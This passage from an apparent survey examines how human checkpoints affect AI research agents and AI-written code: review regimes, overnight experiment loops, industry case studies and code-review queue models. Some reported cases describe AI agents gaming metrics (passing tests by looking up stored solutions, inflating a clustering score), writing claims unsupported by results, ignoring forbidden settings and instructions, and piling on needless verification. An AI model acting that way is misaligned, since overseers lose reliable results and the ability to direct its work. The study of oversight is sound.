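Whether the reviews justify that delay depends on how the team counts the time. If each run takes 3 hours of machine time and the topics run one after another, full automation takes 30 hours to produce two accepted papers, or 15 hours per paper. CoPilot matches that rate if each checkpoint delays the run by 1.25 hours, and Gate-Only matches it at 1.5 hours. Step-by-Step matches it only if the delay is about 12 minutes per checkpoint. A team that runs all ten topics at the same time loses less time to waiting. The comparison also leaves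 out the time somebody needs to find the two acceptable papers among the eight that full automation completes.

The projects were small. *ARC Bench*, the team's published task list for its benchmark, gives estimated computing times of 3 to 13 minutes for the first ten experiments. A flawed design therefore wasted very little computation, and an early check was worthwhile only if it led to a better paper.

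### Early checks and late checks

Liu and colleagues attribute CoPilot's lead to its combination of early and late advice. Early advice makes the experiment feasible. For example, cutting the number of combinations from 240 to 60 let the experiment finish within its time limit. Late advice limits the paper's claims to what the results support, but it cannot supply results that the experiment did not produce.

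The main example is a topic labelled T10, on cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly training it on one part of the available data and testing it on the rest. The agents were to find out which way of dividing the data works best when there is little of it. In the fully automatic run, they planned eight methods, and all eight came out with exactly zero error in their estimates and zero variation, so the results could not show which method was better. The agents wrote the paper anyway, and it passed the check on numbers because the zeros were real outputs of the code.

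In the CoPilot run, the scripted advice was to make sure that the methods gave different results and to claim nothing that was missing from the logs. It also included checking that the slowest method, which leaves out one data point at a time, would fit the time limit. The agents compared nine methods, found differences between them and stated the limitations of their work. The run scored 8.0, against 4.0 for the automatic run. A reviewer who saw only the draft could have removed the unsupported claims, but the paper would still have had no comparison to report.

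T10 is weaker evidence for human review than it first appears. In the automatic run, a program had already detected that the conditions were identical and logged a warning, but the run continued. A rule that stops the run after such a warning might have caught the problem without a reviewer. In the CoPilot run, one agent also questioned during the debate between agents whether the design could detect meaningful differences, which no agent did in the automatic run. The scripts may have prompted the objection, or it may have arisen by chance.

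The totals partly fit the idea that early and late checks complement each other. Suppose a paper is accepted only if its experiment works and its claims are sound, and that these two conditions are independent. Early advice alone raised the number of accepted papers from two to three, and so did late advice alone, so each multiplied the chance of acceptance by 1.5. Together they should multiply it by 2.25 and give four or five accepted papers, but CoPilot had seven. The extra papers could come from an interaction between the two kinds of advice or from chance.

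The evidence that early checks make experiments feasible is weaker. The early-only regime produced eight valid papers, the same number as full automation. Gate-Only produced ten despite receiving less early advice.

### How SmartPause chooses when to ask

In CoPilot mode, the system can also stop at stages other than the six fixed ones. A component called SmartPause estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and calls in the researcher when the estimate exceeds a threshold. This is a form of triggered review in which the trigger changes with use. According to AutoResearchClaw's guide, SmartPause uses a quality score for the stage's output, the stage's importance, how often the researcher has rejected work from that stage, and the model's confidence. Thresholds are lower for hypotheses and experimental designs, so the system stops more readily at those stages.

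Each approval or rejection adjusts the thresholds. If a researcher often rejects the literature selection, later runs stop there more often, and if the researcher always approves it, later runs continue without stopping for approval. According to the guide, this adjustment takes five or more runs.

SmartPause saves the most time when reviewers approve only good work. A hurried researcher who approves everything trains the system to stop pausing for review, and errors at those stages then go unseen. A low rejection rate can mean either that the work has few errors or that the reviewer misses them, so a team that relies on SmartPause still needs to audit some of the skipped stages.

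The experiment does not show how well SmartPause works, because CoPilot combined it with the six fixed stages and no regime used it alone. Scripts are also a poor test of a mechanism that adapts to an individual researcher's decisions.

### How strong the evidence is

Ten topics are too few to rank the regimes with confidence. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a gap of five or more accepted papers would arise about 7% of the time if CoPilot and full automation were equally good. A gap of two or more, like the one between CoPilot and Gate-Only or Step-by-Step, would arise about 65% of the time if the regimes were equally good. The test treats the regimes as separate samples, but they share the same topics, so a topic-by-topic comparison could be more precise.

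Late-only and full automation are identical until stage 14, because neither has human input before then, yet late-only had four invalid runs and full automation had two. Most invalid runs in the experiment failed because the earlier stages had left no usable results, so this difference is probably chance. CoPilot's lead over Gate-Only in accepted papers is the same size, so it could also be chance.

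A more serious problem is that the system may have graded all of its own papers. The two scores for T10 come from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality check. If the other scores do too, human input at that stage could have affected the grades directly. The four regimes with input at stage 20 also have the four highest mean scores. A final human check may improve papers, but the experiment can't separate that from an effect on the grading.

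Acceptance does not guarantee sound results. When Liu and colleagues removed the check on numbers from the fully automatic version, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of the five contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

The benefit was much smaller in a stricter test. On 25 topics, two AI reviewers graded the code, its execution and the analysis of the results against a detailed list of criteria, and rechecked any large disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, CoPilot scored 0.648 and full automation 0.596, a gain of 9%. The mean score rose by 80% in the test of complete papers, but the two tests measure different things because the stricter one leaves out the writing. More than three quarters of the gain in the stricter test came from the analysis of results, where one would expect human advice on claims to help.

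Human graders might also rank the papers differently. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports grades from six human experts and three AI models for three papers written by an automated system for research on geographic data. The humans' average grade was 6.01 out of 10 and the models' was 7.73, with some of the largest differences on rigour. The models' average rose from 7.2 for the first paper to 8.1 for the third, while the human average stayed at about 6 for all three. Human readers may therefore see no improvement when machine-given scores rise.

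Liu and colleagues also report the experiment inconsistently. They give 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step in the text, but 6 and 23 in the table. SmartPause could account for some of CoPilot's extra interventions, but they do not explain the difference. If the higher numbers apply to each run, CoPilot needs 38 interventions per extra accepted paper and Step-by-Step needs 97, and Gate-Only becomes the regime that needs by far the fewest, at 10. They also call Gate-Only the only regime with ten valid papers, although Step-by-Step also has ten. Finally, they say the ten topics include reinforcement learning and finance, but neither is among the benchmark's first ten topics, which they say they used.

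The large gap between CoPilot and full automation is the result most likely to hold up, although its size is uncertain. The evidence is inconclusive on whether six checkpoints are better than three.

### Advice or checkpoints

The number of interventions explains the results poorly. Three regimes had three interventions each and produced five, three and three accepted papers. Thorough had eight and also produced three. It covers only one of CoPilot's six stages, the hypotheses. Its next intervention came after the agents had designed the experiment, written the code and planned the computing time.

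Step-by-Step's result is harder to explain, because it covers all six of CoPilot's stages. If it received the same scripts there, its runs had all of CoPilot's advice plus 17 other interventions, most of them approvals. Liu and colleagues argue that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but a bare approval gives the agents no new information, so it is unclear why it would lower paper quality. Perhaps the approvals became part of the agents' instructions and distracted them, or the scripts for Step-by-Step contained less advice than the description suggests. The result could also be due to chance. Live reviewers at 23 checkpoints could do harm that a script can't, since people get tired and sometimes make good work worse.

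No regime separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the pause. A team could do so by giving the agents all six scripts at the start and letting them run without stopping. AutoResearchClaw already allows this. Its guide describes a command that attaches advice to any later stage, and the agents receive the advice when they reach that stage. An expert could have written much of the advice on T10 before the run, such as the instruction to make sure that the methods give different results. If advice given in advance works as well, teams could get most of the benefit without waiting, and would need checkpoints only for advice that depends on what the agents have done.

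*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that content matters. The team, from Meta's research group FAIR, had an agent build benchmarks (sets of test tasks) for other research agents. The agent revised each benchmark ten times, trying to make it harder while keeping it fair. AI judges rejected versions with faults such as leaked answers or impossible tasks. Lower model scores on an accepted benchmark counted as a better result for the agent.

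One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if researchers have answered a reviewer's criticism of their paper. With one sentence of human direction at the start, a model that played no part in the agent's revisions scored 81 out of 100. With a detailed specification and a selected set of sources, it scored 39. When the agent had no direction and chose its own subject, the model scored 80 on the result. The person intervened once in each directed version, before the work began, so the number of checkpoints can't explain the difference between them. However, the detailed version also included source material, and the undirected version was a single run on a different subject.

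Li and colleagues also tested advice in the middle of a run. The agent had stopped making progress after five rounds on another benchmark, about bugs that quietly make a model's training worse. They split the run into two copies and gave one three instructions: set tasks that take several hours, use the complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by testing how the program behaves. The best version from that copy lowered the score of the model that built it to 64.2, compared with 88.1 for the copy without advice. A person could have given these instructions at the start, but might not have known they were needed until the agent got stuck.

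Some human input can't be prepared in advance. NORA, the system for geographic research, has nine fixed checkpoints, including the choice of an idea, permission to download restricted data, approval before it uses artificial data, and the final submission. Some apply only if the situation arises. In three case studies, Zhou, Huang and colleagues counted about twelve, seven and five interventions. Many of these had little to do with judging the work. In a study of crime in Atlanta, for example, the researcher supplied an access key for census data and a file of police records that the agents had failed to download. Such a stop causes a delay like any other checkpoint, but the agents can't do the planned analysis without the missing data.

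The case with the most interventions still contained a serious error. The agents estimated ground-floor heights in a New Jersey town from street photographs to assess flood risk. The researcher corrected the agents' choice of software, data and methods about a dozen times. But the map the agents used to find the houses was incomplete, so they missed roughly 80 available photographs, which affected every later statistic.

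## Machine-learning experiments run by agents in industry

A machine-learning experiment can take five minutes or six days, and its length largely determines how much a review slows the work. In 2026, teams at Amazon, Meta and Nokia described agents that run such experiments one after another, and two university groups published similar studies. Few of these groups measured the reviewers' time.

### A night of five-minute experiments

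*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small program that lets an agent improve the training of a language model overnight. The agent edits one file of training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another. The person writes only the instructions. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

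Suppose a person had to approve every change before the agent trained on it. If the reviewer stayed at the screen and answered within five minutes, the agent could run 50 experiments overnight. If each approval took half an hour, it could run 14, and with the 4.5-hour delay from the earlier example, only one. If the reviewer slept through the night, the agent could run none.

These approvals would also save very little time. A change that makes the model worse wastes only five minutes, so a check that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves by preventing failed runs, even if every change is bad and the reviewer catches them all. Because the agent undoes each failed change, failures don't accumulate the way the interval formula for long runs assumes. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses a similar loop to search for new model designs, therefore includes the instruction "do NOT pause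 to ask the human if you should continue".

A person can review only the changes that the agent keeps, rather than every experiment. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Pausing the agent for a half-hour review of each change would add 10 hours, compared with 350 hours for all 700 experiments. The reviewer can look for problems that the agent's score doesn't reveal, such as a change that helps only a very small model. Karpathy tested for this by applying the 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried Karpathy's program on company data and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments in one night. Kahn doesn't report how long either of them spent reading the results.

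### Ten weeks of longer experiments

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, put one agent in charge of designing an unusual image-recognition model on a shared computing cluster at University College Dublin. Over about ten weeks, the agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time. The median run took 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. Training and waiting for computers took up about 90% of the elapsed time, and the agent spent the other 10% on tasks such as reading papers and editing code.

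Ten weeks are 1,680 hours, which can stand for the machine time H/s in the speedup formula. Nobody measured how long people would have needed for the same work, so H is unknown, but it cancels out when the speedup with reviews is divided by the speedup without them:

share of the speedup kept = (H/s) / (H/s + kc)

Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions, including the initial brief and the decision to stop. If each of the other seven had delayed the Dublin project by 4.5 hours, it would have kept 98% of its speedup. The same seven delays would leave the 5-hour project from the first section with only 14% of its speedup. Requiring approval for every idea would have slowed the Dublin project more. With 100 approvals, it would have kept 79% of its speedup if each took 4.5 hours and 41% if each took a full day.

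The daily oversight probably added almost nothing to the elapsed time, because a person can watch for failures while the experiments run. Safdar and Saadeldin put the labour at one to two hours a day during active phases. Over 50 working days that would be 50 to 100 hours, or half an hour to an hour per idea. Someone who did nothing else could supervise four to eight such projects at once, and a team with more would need a second supervisor. Longer experiments make each review a smaller share of the elapsed time, but they don't reduce daily supervision, which continues for as long as the project does.

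The job counts and run lengths describe the runs themselves, in rounded form. The 90% and the hours of oversight are approximations.

The supervisors might have saved time by intervening earlier. At one stage the agent tried 29 changes in a row, mostly to settings. Only six helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept proposing similar changes until the supervisors gave it access to research papers and permission to change the code more deeply. The share of ideas that involved new code then rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Since the supervisors made several interventions at once in a single project, the study can't show which intervention helped.

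### What a failed iteration costs

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's approach for 12 weeks on two systems for Amazon's book recommendations. One system finds books a customer is likely to buy next, and each iteration on it took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors (GPUs). The other sorts books into a hierarchy of clusters, and each iteration on it took 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU.

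On the slow system, 18% of more than 60 iterations failed for technical reasons such as lack of memory. That is about 11 iterations, or roughly 100 to 210 hours if each ran to its usual length. On the fast system, the evaluation program kept exceeding its time limit, so 11 iterations in a row failed before a person intervened. Those 11 would have taken between 1 and 10 hours. About 65% of the fast system's iterations were productive, and Chandran and colleagues did not consider the unproductive ones a major concern because each took so little time.

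These figures limit how much time a human check before each launch could save. If an iteration on the slow system takes 14 hours, the middle of the range, failures waste at most 2.5 hours per iteration on average. A check that delays every launch by 4.5 hours would therefore lose more time than it saves. A half-hour check is worthwhile if the reviewer catches at least a fifth of the failures. On the fast system, unproductive iterations waste about 10 minutes per launch, so even a reviewer who foresaw all of them would have to respond in less time than that for the check to save time.

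| Length of one iteration | Half-hour delay per approval | 4.5-hour delay per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (Karpathy's program) | 7 times | 55 times |
| 29 minutes (Amazon's fast system, middle of range) | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 2.5 hours (median run in Dublin) | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 14 hours (Amazon's slow system, middle of range) | 1.04 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 days (longest run in Dublin) | 1.003 times | 1.03 times |

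*Duration of the work if every iteration waits for approval, compared with no approvals.*

On the slow system, an AI agent called the Code Fixer checks each training script before launch and rewrites any faulty parts. The first time it ran, it corrected 14 faults, one of which would have left a job meant for eight GPUs running on one for more than 10 hours. The Code Fixer replaced another AI agent, which had only described the faults and left the first agent to correct them. Without it, an engineer would have to be available whenever a script was ready, including at night. Chandran and colleagues don't report how many faults it missed. On the fast system, the agent simply tries its changes, and a program undoes those that fail. The researchers suggest preventing failures where iterations take a lot of time or compute and undoing them where iterations take little, but note that this advice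 is based on only two systems.

A person still reviewed the fast system between its 15 runs, or about once every ten iterations. In one review, the person found that the agent was raising its score by splitting the books into ever smaller clusters, many of which ended up with a single book. A check of the code would not have found this, because the code worked and the score was correct. One of the reviewer's own ideas, using only the books' content as input, lowered the best score from 0.692 to 0.633. Another, adding data on customer behaviour, then raised it to 0.735.

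Chandran and colleagues measured iteration times, failures and scores. They estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of an engineer's work, but that figure includes the labour equivalent of iterations the slow system wasted, which is hard to count as a saving.

### Meta's checkpoints at every stage

*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves the models Meta uses to rank advertisements. A senior engineer needs days to weeks to take one idea from hypothesis to finished proposal. The agent does this work but stops for an engineer's input at four points. The engineer first approves one of the agent's hypotheses or substitutes another. She then confirms the planned experiments and their computing budget. After the experiments have run, she confirms the results and the statistical analysis. Finally, she revises the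 agent's proposal and sends it to the company's standard review.

None of these four checkpoints falls between writing the code and launching the training. The agent sometimes calls functions that don't exist, but automatic checks catch these errors before launch. The engineers therefore spend their time mainly on questions such as whether an idea is worth testing and whether a result is convincing.

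Gao and colleagues don't publish the share of proposals that pass without rework. They report only that, among proposals with statistically significant results, the agent's passed at a "much higher rate" than those from the earlier manual process. They divide the techniques the agent tried into five families. A majority of the agent's candidates passed in two families, and results were mixed in the other three. The comparison with the manual process may overstate the agent's performance, because before a proposal reaches the standard review, an engineer has already approved or replaced the hypothesis, confirmed the analysis and revised the text.

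They don't give the hours saved either. They report "multiple times the productivity" in completed iterations per engineer-week, and count an iteration as complete even if it ends in a documented failure. This measures labour, so it doesn't show how long an iteration took from start to finish. If a manual iteration took 80 working hours, four checkpoints of 4.5 hours each would limit the speedup to 4.4 times, however fast the agent was. If it took 24 hours, the limit would be 1.3 times. These limits count only the new reviews, not the standard review that both processes need.

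Gao and colleagues also tried a version in which engineers chose the hypotheses while scripts carried out individual steps. This version gained less, and they conclude that the main benefit comes from an agent that moves from one phase to the next without handing the work back to an engineer. The agent still stops at the four checkpoints, where an engineer has to judge the work but doesn't have to carry out the next phase.

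The longer a result waits for review, the more likely it is also to become obsolete, because engineers keep updating the models that the agent is trying to improve. These updates have sometimes erased gains that the agent had found.

### Checks that crowd out research

In some projects, people helped most by stopping checks. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, ran eight trials at Fudan University in which agents developed algorithms for chip-design software. The agents and their coordinating programs repeatedly audited settled results and sometimes required another audit before continuing. In a project on simplifying logic circuits, 4 of 16 selected interventions cut back such procedures, for example by limiting reviews to issues that mattered. Because Zhu and colleagues selected the 16 interventions, the 25% is not the share among all interventions,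 and it does not measure the time people spent.

Under the rule for when a checkpoint is worth its cost, repeating the same kind of check is wasteful. Once a sound check has confirmed a result, the remaining chance of an error, p, is small, so a second check of the same kind is unlikely to find one but costs as much as the first. A different kind of check can still be valuable. In one of the trials, a program that was supposed to optimize circuits passed hundreds of tests by looking up stored solutions. Testing it on circuits outside its archive exposed the problem.

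In another trial, a counterexample disproved a guarantee that the agents had proposed for connecting points with short wires. Fifty-three minutes later, and 4.8 hours after that line of work began, they found a construction that worked. Zhu and colleagues took these times from the project's records, but the supervising author made the estimate of a few active hours a week from memory after the trials.

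Dong and colleagues examined 182 cases in which coding agents had become less efficient and attributed 114 of them to excessive procedure, including 67 to excessive verification. In *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), agents modified a small model that processes images and text. The larger runs spent 27% to 68% of their attempts on holdout checks, which test a change on reserved data, and tried few new ideas.

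The same study recommends three brief human checks. A person would confirm what the agent is trying to improve, choose between different kinds of changes, and run the final test on the reserved data. Having a person run the final test also keeps the agent from adjusting its work to fit that test. The study's comparisons between larger and smaller runs are rough because most of the runs also differed in other ways.

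### Unplanned interventions

In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) had agents build a search system for Nokia Bell Labs that matches reports of telecom faults with documents that help resolve them. The agents often went idle or stopped early, although they were instructed never to stop. They also left GPU memory unused, and one of the three AI models often repeated experiments. The researchers had to keep stepping in, which they call "babysitting".

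An agent that stops unexpectedly causes the same kind of delay as a blocking checkpoint, but nobody knows it is waiting. If it stops at seven in the evening and someone notices at nine the next morning, the project loses 14 hours, enough for 168 five-minute experiments or one iteration of Amazon's slow system. Min and colleagues got the best results from a short script that restarts the agent whenever it exits. The script keeps the work going but can't evaluate whether the next experiment is worth running.

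The agents' best system ranked a correct document first for 34% of queries, compared with 38% for the best system built by people. The agents' project took 10 weeks and the human one about 10 months. Min and colleagues point out that the comparison is not controlled, because the agents started with data, code and an evaluation method that people had prepared. The 17 experiments that led to the agents' best system used no more than one GPU-week of computing, so most of the 10 weeks went to other work, including study design and other series of experiments. Min and colleagues measured the search results but only estimated the cost, at $150 to $200 per series of experiments with the AI model that produced the best system. They neither counted nor timed their interventions, so the labour cost of supervising the agents is unknown.

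Their results also suggest that advice given in advance cannot fully replace checkpoints. In some series, the instructions described techniques from the best human-built system, such as combining several models, but no agent tried them. At Amazon, an agent repeated a training setting at least six times although its instructions ruled it out, and the agent in Dublin did not explore several of the directions in its brief. A program can block a forbidden setting, but someone has to read the agent's log to notice that it has ignored a suggestion.

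## Human review of code written by AI

Few research teams record how long their reviewers take, but software projects log every step of a review. Researchers can follow thousands of changes from submission to approval, see where each one waited, and find the ones that nobody reviewed. The logs measure only elapsed time, so researchers can't tell from them how long a reviewer spent reading.

### How a change gets into the code

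A developer or an agent proposes a change to a project's shared code by opening a pull request. Automated tests check the change, and then it waits for a reviewer, who approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions. If the author revises the change, the reviewer reads it again. After approval, someone merges it into the shared code. Any work that builds on the change has to wait for the review, but the author can start an unrelated task in the meantime.

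*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides this time into three phases. Coding lasts from the first saved piece of work until the author opens the pull request. Pickup lasts until another person first responds, and most of it is waiting. Review lasts from that response until someone merges or closes the pull request, and includes more waiting whenever the change goes back to the author. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies a further wait between approval and merging, which a project could avoid by merging changes automatically once approved.

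Waits for code review could be short before AI agents. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 case study of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, found that developers waited a median of less than an hour for first feedback on small changes and about 5 hours on very large ones. Half of all changes finished review in under 4 hours. The median developer submitted about three changes a week and reviewed four, so each reviewer's queue was probably short.

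### Whether review absorbs the gain

In July 2025, Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, published figures suggesting that longer reviews cancel much of the gains from AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that, across more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, heavy use of AI was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer review times. According to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, measures of delivery across the whole organisation stayed flat.

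The data are correlational, and teams that use AI heavily may also have newer products or tighter deadlines. The company also has an interest in showing that customers need to measure more than output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites the figures as evidence of a code review bottleneck, but treats industry reports in general as supplementary evidence because their sponsors may bias them. The percentages don't show how many hours or days the delay adds, since a 91% increase would turn four hours into less than eight, or two days into nearly four.

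If the teams merged almost twice as many pull requests, review can't have held their throughput at the old level, but it did make each change take longer. The average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, so the two increases together would mean that developers had to keep track of about 3.8 times as many pull requests under review at any moment.

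Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and shows a larger slowdown. Under high AI adoption, the median time in review was 5.4 times as long as under low adoption, and the median wait for a first review was 2.6 times as long, according to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* The number of pull requests merged without any review was also 31.3% higher.

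He and colleagues had more detailed data from a single company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests each. The researchers attribute a factor of about 1.5 to the developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest also came from AI.

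The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. They left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%, and most of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. An AI system reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

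Human work increased, but these shares don't show it because the total grew so much. Based on these shares, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The number with no human review grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved twice as many without comment. Detailed review grew more slowly than the amount of code, and most of the additional pull requests got an approval without comment or no human review.

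The study supports the claim that AI lengthens reviews, but it measured a much smaller difference than the company reports did. After June 2025, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer from first human response to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. This comparison can't show how much the queue grew, because both kinds of pull request waited in it. Company-wide data show more of the change. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure recovered because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review.

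He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell suddenly. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. But reverts miss many defects, and the company may have used AI mainly for safer changes. A count of reverts would not capture production incidents, which Faros reports more than tripled per pull request under high AI adoption.

### Merging without review

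A team with more submissions than it can review can let the queue grow or accept changes with less scrutiny. The company did both, and reduced scrutiny can also be common in public projects.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in 2,807 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Within the same repositories, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones.

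Even when a pull request is merged in six minutes, the developer who launched the agent may have read the code before the pull request was opened, since several agents open pull requests through that developer's account. Owners or members of the project launched 44% of the agent pull requests but wrote only 28% of the human ones, so many launchers probably had the authority to merge their agent's work. Russo's count of comments includes those from bots, so a comment doesn't prove that a person looked at the code.

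Some projects take much longer than others to handle pull requests from agents. Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long these pull requests stayed open, after allowing for the size of the change, the agent and project characteristics. A typical merge time for "agent code" therefore combines very different review practices.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that public projects merged agent pull requests several times faster than human ones and reviewed them less often. For 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent code appears to get more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer,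 and less if not.

Their data also show that merging without human review can be temporary. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merging without human review became more common over roughly the same period. This may be because its developers were working towards a target for merged pull requests and AI systems had taken over part of the reviewing.

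Pull requests that received less review were not consistently reverted more often. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked merged pull requests for 90 days, using data from the same months as Russo's. Projects reverted 11.5% of pull requests by humans, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. Revert rates for the other three agents did not clearly differ from the human rate. Codex had the lowest revert rate even though it also had the lowest share of pull requests with a recorded review, at 5.4%. However, people may have given Codex easier tasks, and maintainers who don't read changes may not notice which ones they should revert.

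The median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code's pull requests and 1 to 4 hours for those of the other agents. Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with fewer than 100. Their size may explain the longer wait better than which agent wrote them.

### When submissions double and reviewers don't

The queue model from the section on splitting work shows how a team's response affects both delay and errors. Suppose a team submits 6 pull requests a day to one reviewer, who can review 10. A pull request then takes an average of 1/(10 − 6) days to get through review, or 2 hours of an eight-hour day. If one pull request in ten has a serious flaw and the reviewer catches half of these flaws, the team merges 0.3 flawed changes a day.

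The team then adopts agents and submits 12 pull requests a day. If the reviewer keeps reading each one as carefully as before, the backlog grows by 2 a day. After four working weeks, 40 pull requests are waiting and a new one waits four days for review.

| Response | Reviews per day | Average time in review | Flawed changes merged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents (6 submissions) | 6 | 2 hours | 0.3 |
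| Review everything carefully | 10 | keeps growing | 0.5 |
| Merge half without review | 6 | 1 hour | 0.9 |
| Review everything in half the time | 12 | 1 hour | 1.0 |
| Add a second reviewer with a shared queue | 12 | 1.25 hours | 0.6 |

*A team that submits 12 pull requests a day, except in the first row. A hurried review is assumed to catch one flaw in five.*

Merging half the changes without review and hurrying through all of them both make the average time in review shorter than it was before the agents, and both roughly triple the number of flawed changes merged. A manager who tracked only the time to merge would conclude that review had improved. To find out whether it had, the team also has to record how many changes a person read and test whether reviewers catch known errors.

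Adding a reviewer keeps the share of flawed changes at 5%, but the number of flawed changes merged each day still doubles because the team merges twice as much code. The example also assumes that pull requests stay the same size, but Faros found they were 51% larger under high AI adoption. If each one takes 50% longer to read, the original reviewer can handle only 6.7 a day. To keep the wait at 2 hours, she could review fewer than 3 of the 12 pull requests.

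Delays can grow substantially even when reviewers aren't near their limit. In the same model, if reviewers were using about a third of their capacity, 98% more submissions make the average time in review 91% longer. The match with the 2025 company data shows that an ordinary queue is enough to explain a delay of that size, but it doesn't confirm the model, since many other changes could produce the same percentage.

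### What AI reviewers change

AI systems can also review code, with almost no wait for a first response. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 8.8% had a detectable AI review. The median wait for the first review was 1.2 minutes when different products wrote and reviewed the code, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did both.

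The people who maintain a project usually still decide what goes into it, so a faster first response doesn't necessarily lead to a faster merge. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers whose projects began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with 1,902 whose projects did not. After the tool arrived, the maintainers who had it handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Human submissions jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

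Copilot-reviewed pull requests from human accounts were 4.2% more likely to be merged at any given moment than pull requests Copilot had not reviewed. Those from automated accounts were 21.5% less likely. The second result provides little evidence about AI agents, because most of these accounts were older bots that follow fixed rules. The comparison group also included all submissions that Copilot didn't review, including human ones, so part of the gap may exist because maintainers merge bot submissions more slowly anyway.

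The advantage also shrinks as changes get larger. In a model that accounts for size, Copilot-reviewed pull requests of average size had a 15.7% higher chance of merging at any moment. Each doubling of the added code lowered that chance by about 2%, so a pull request 16 times the average size would keep an advantage of about 6.5%.

For a maintainer with little spare time, 10% more submissions can outweigh such gains. If a maintainer can review 10 submissions a day and arrivals rise from 8 to 8.8 a day, the average time in review increases from half a day to about 0.83 days. An AI reviewer shortens the queue only if it saves the maintainer more reading than it adds through new submissions and comments.

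Much of the feedback from AI code reviewers may not save human reviewers any reading. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests from AI agents that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. In 60% of 98 pull requests that projects closed after an AI-only review, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important problem, according to a keyword-based count. The gap in merge rates doesn't prove that the AI reviews were at fault, since people may have ignored those pull requests as not useful to them.

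*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and as AI reviewers improve, there are fewer defects that only a human would catch. This argument holds where human review takes more time than it saves. Suppose one change in ten has a flaw, a human catches half of the flaws, a missed flaw wastes 20 hours, and each review takes half an hour. The review then saves an hour on average. If an AI reviewer removes 60% of the flaws first, the human review saves only 0.4 hours, which is less than the time it takes. But if a missed flaw wastes 100 hours, human review after the AI review still saves 2 hours on average.

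That calculation assumes that people catch the remaining flaws as often as the original ones. If the AI reviewer removes the obvious flaws, the rest are probably harder for people to find too, which strengthens the case against human review. But flaws that depend on the project's goals may be easier for its maintainers to spot than for an AI system. Merge times and revert rates don't show how many such flaws there are.

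### Who does the remaining work

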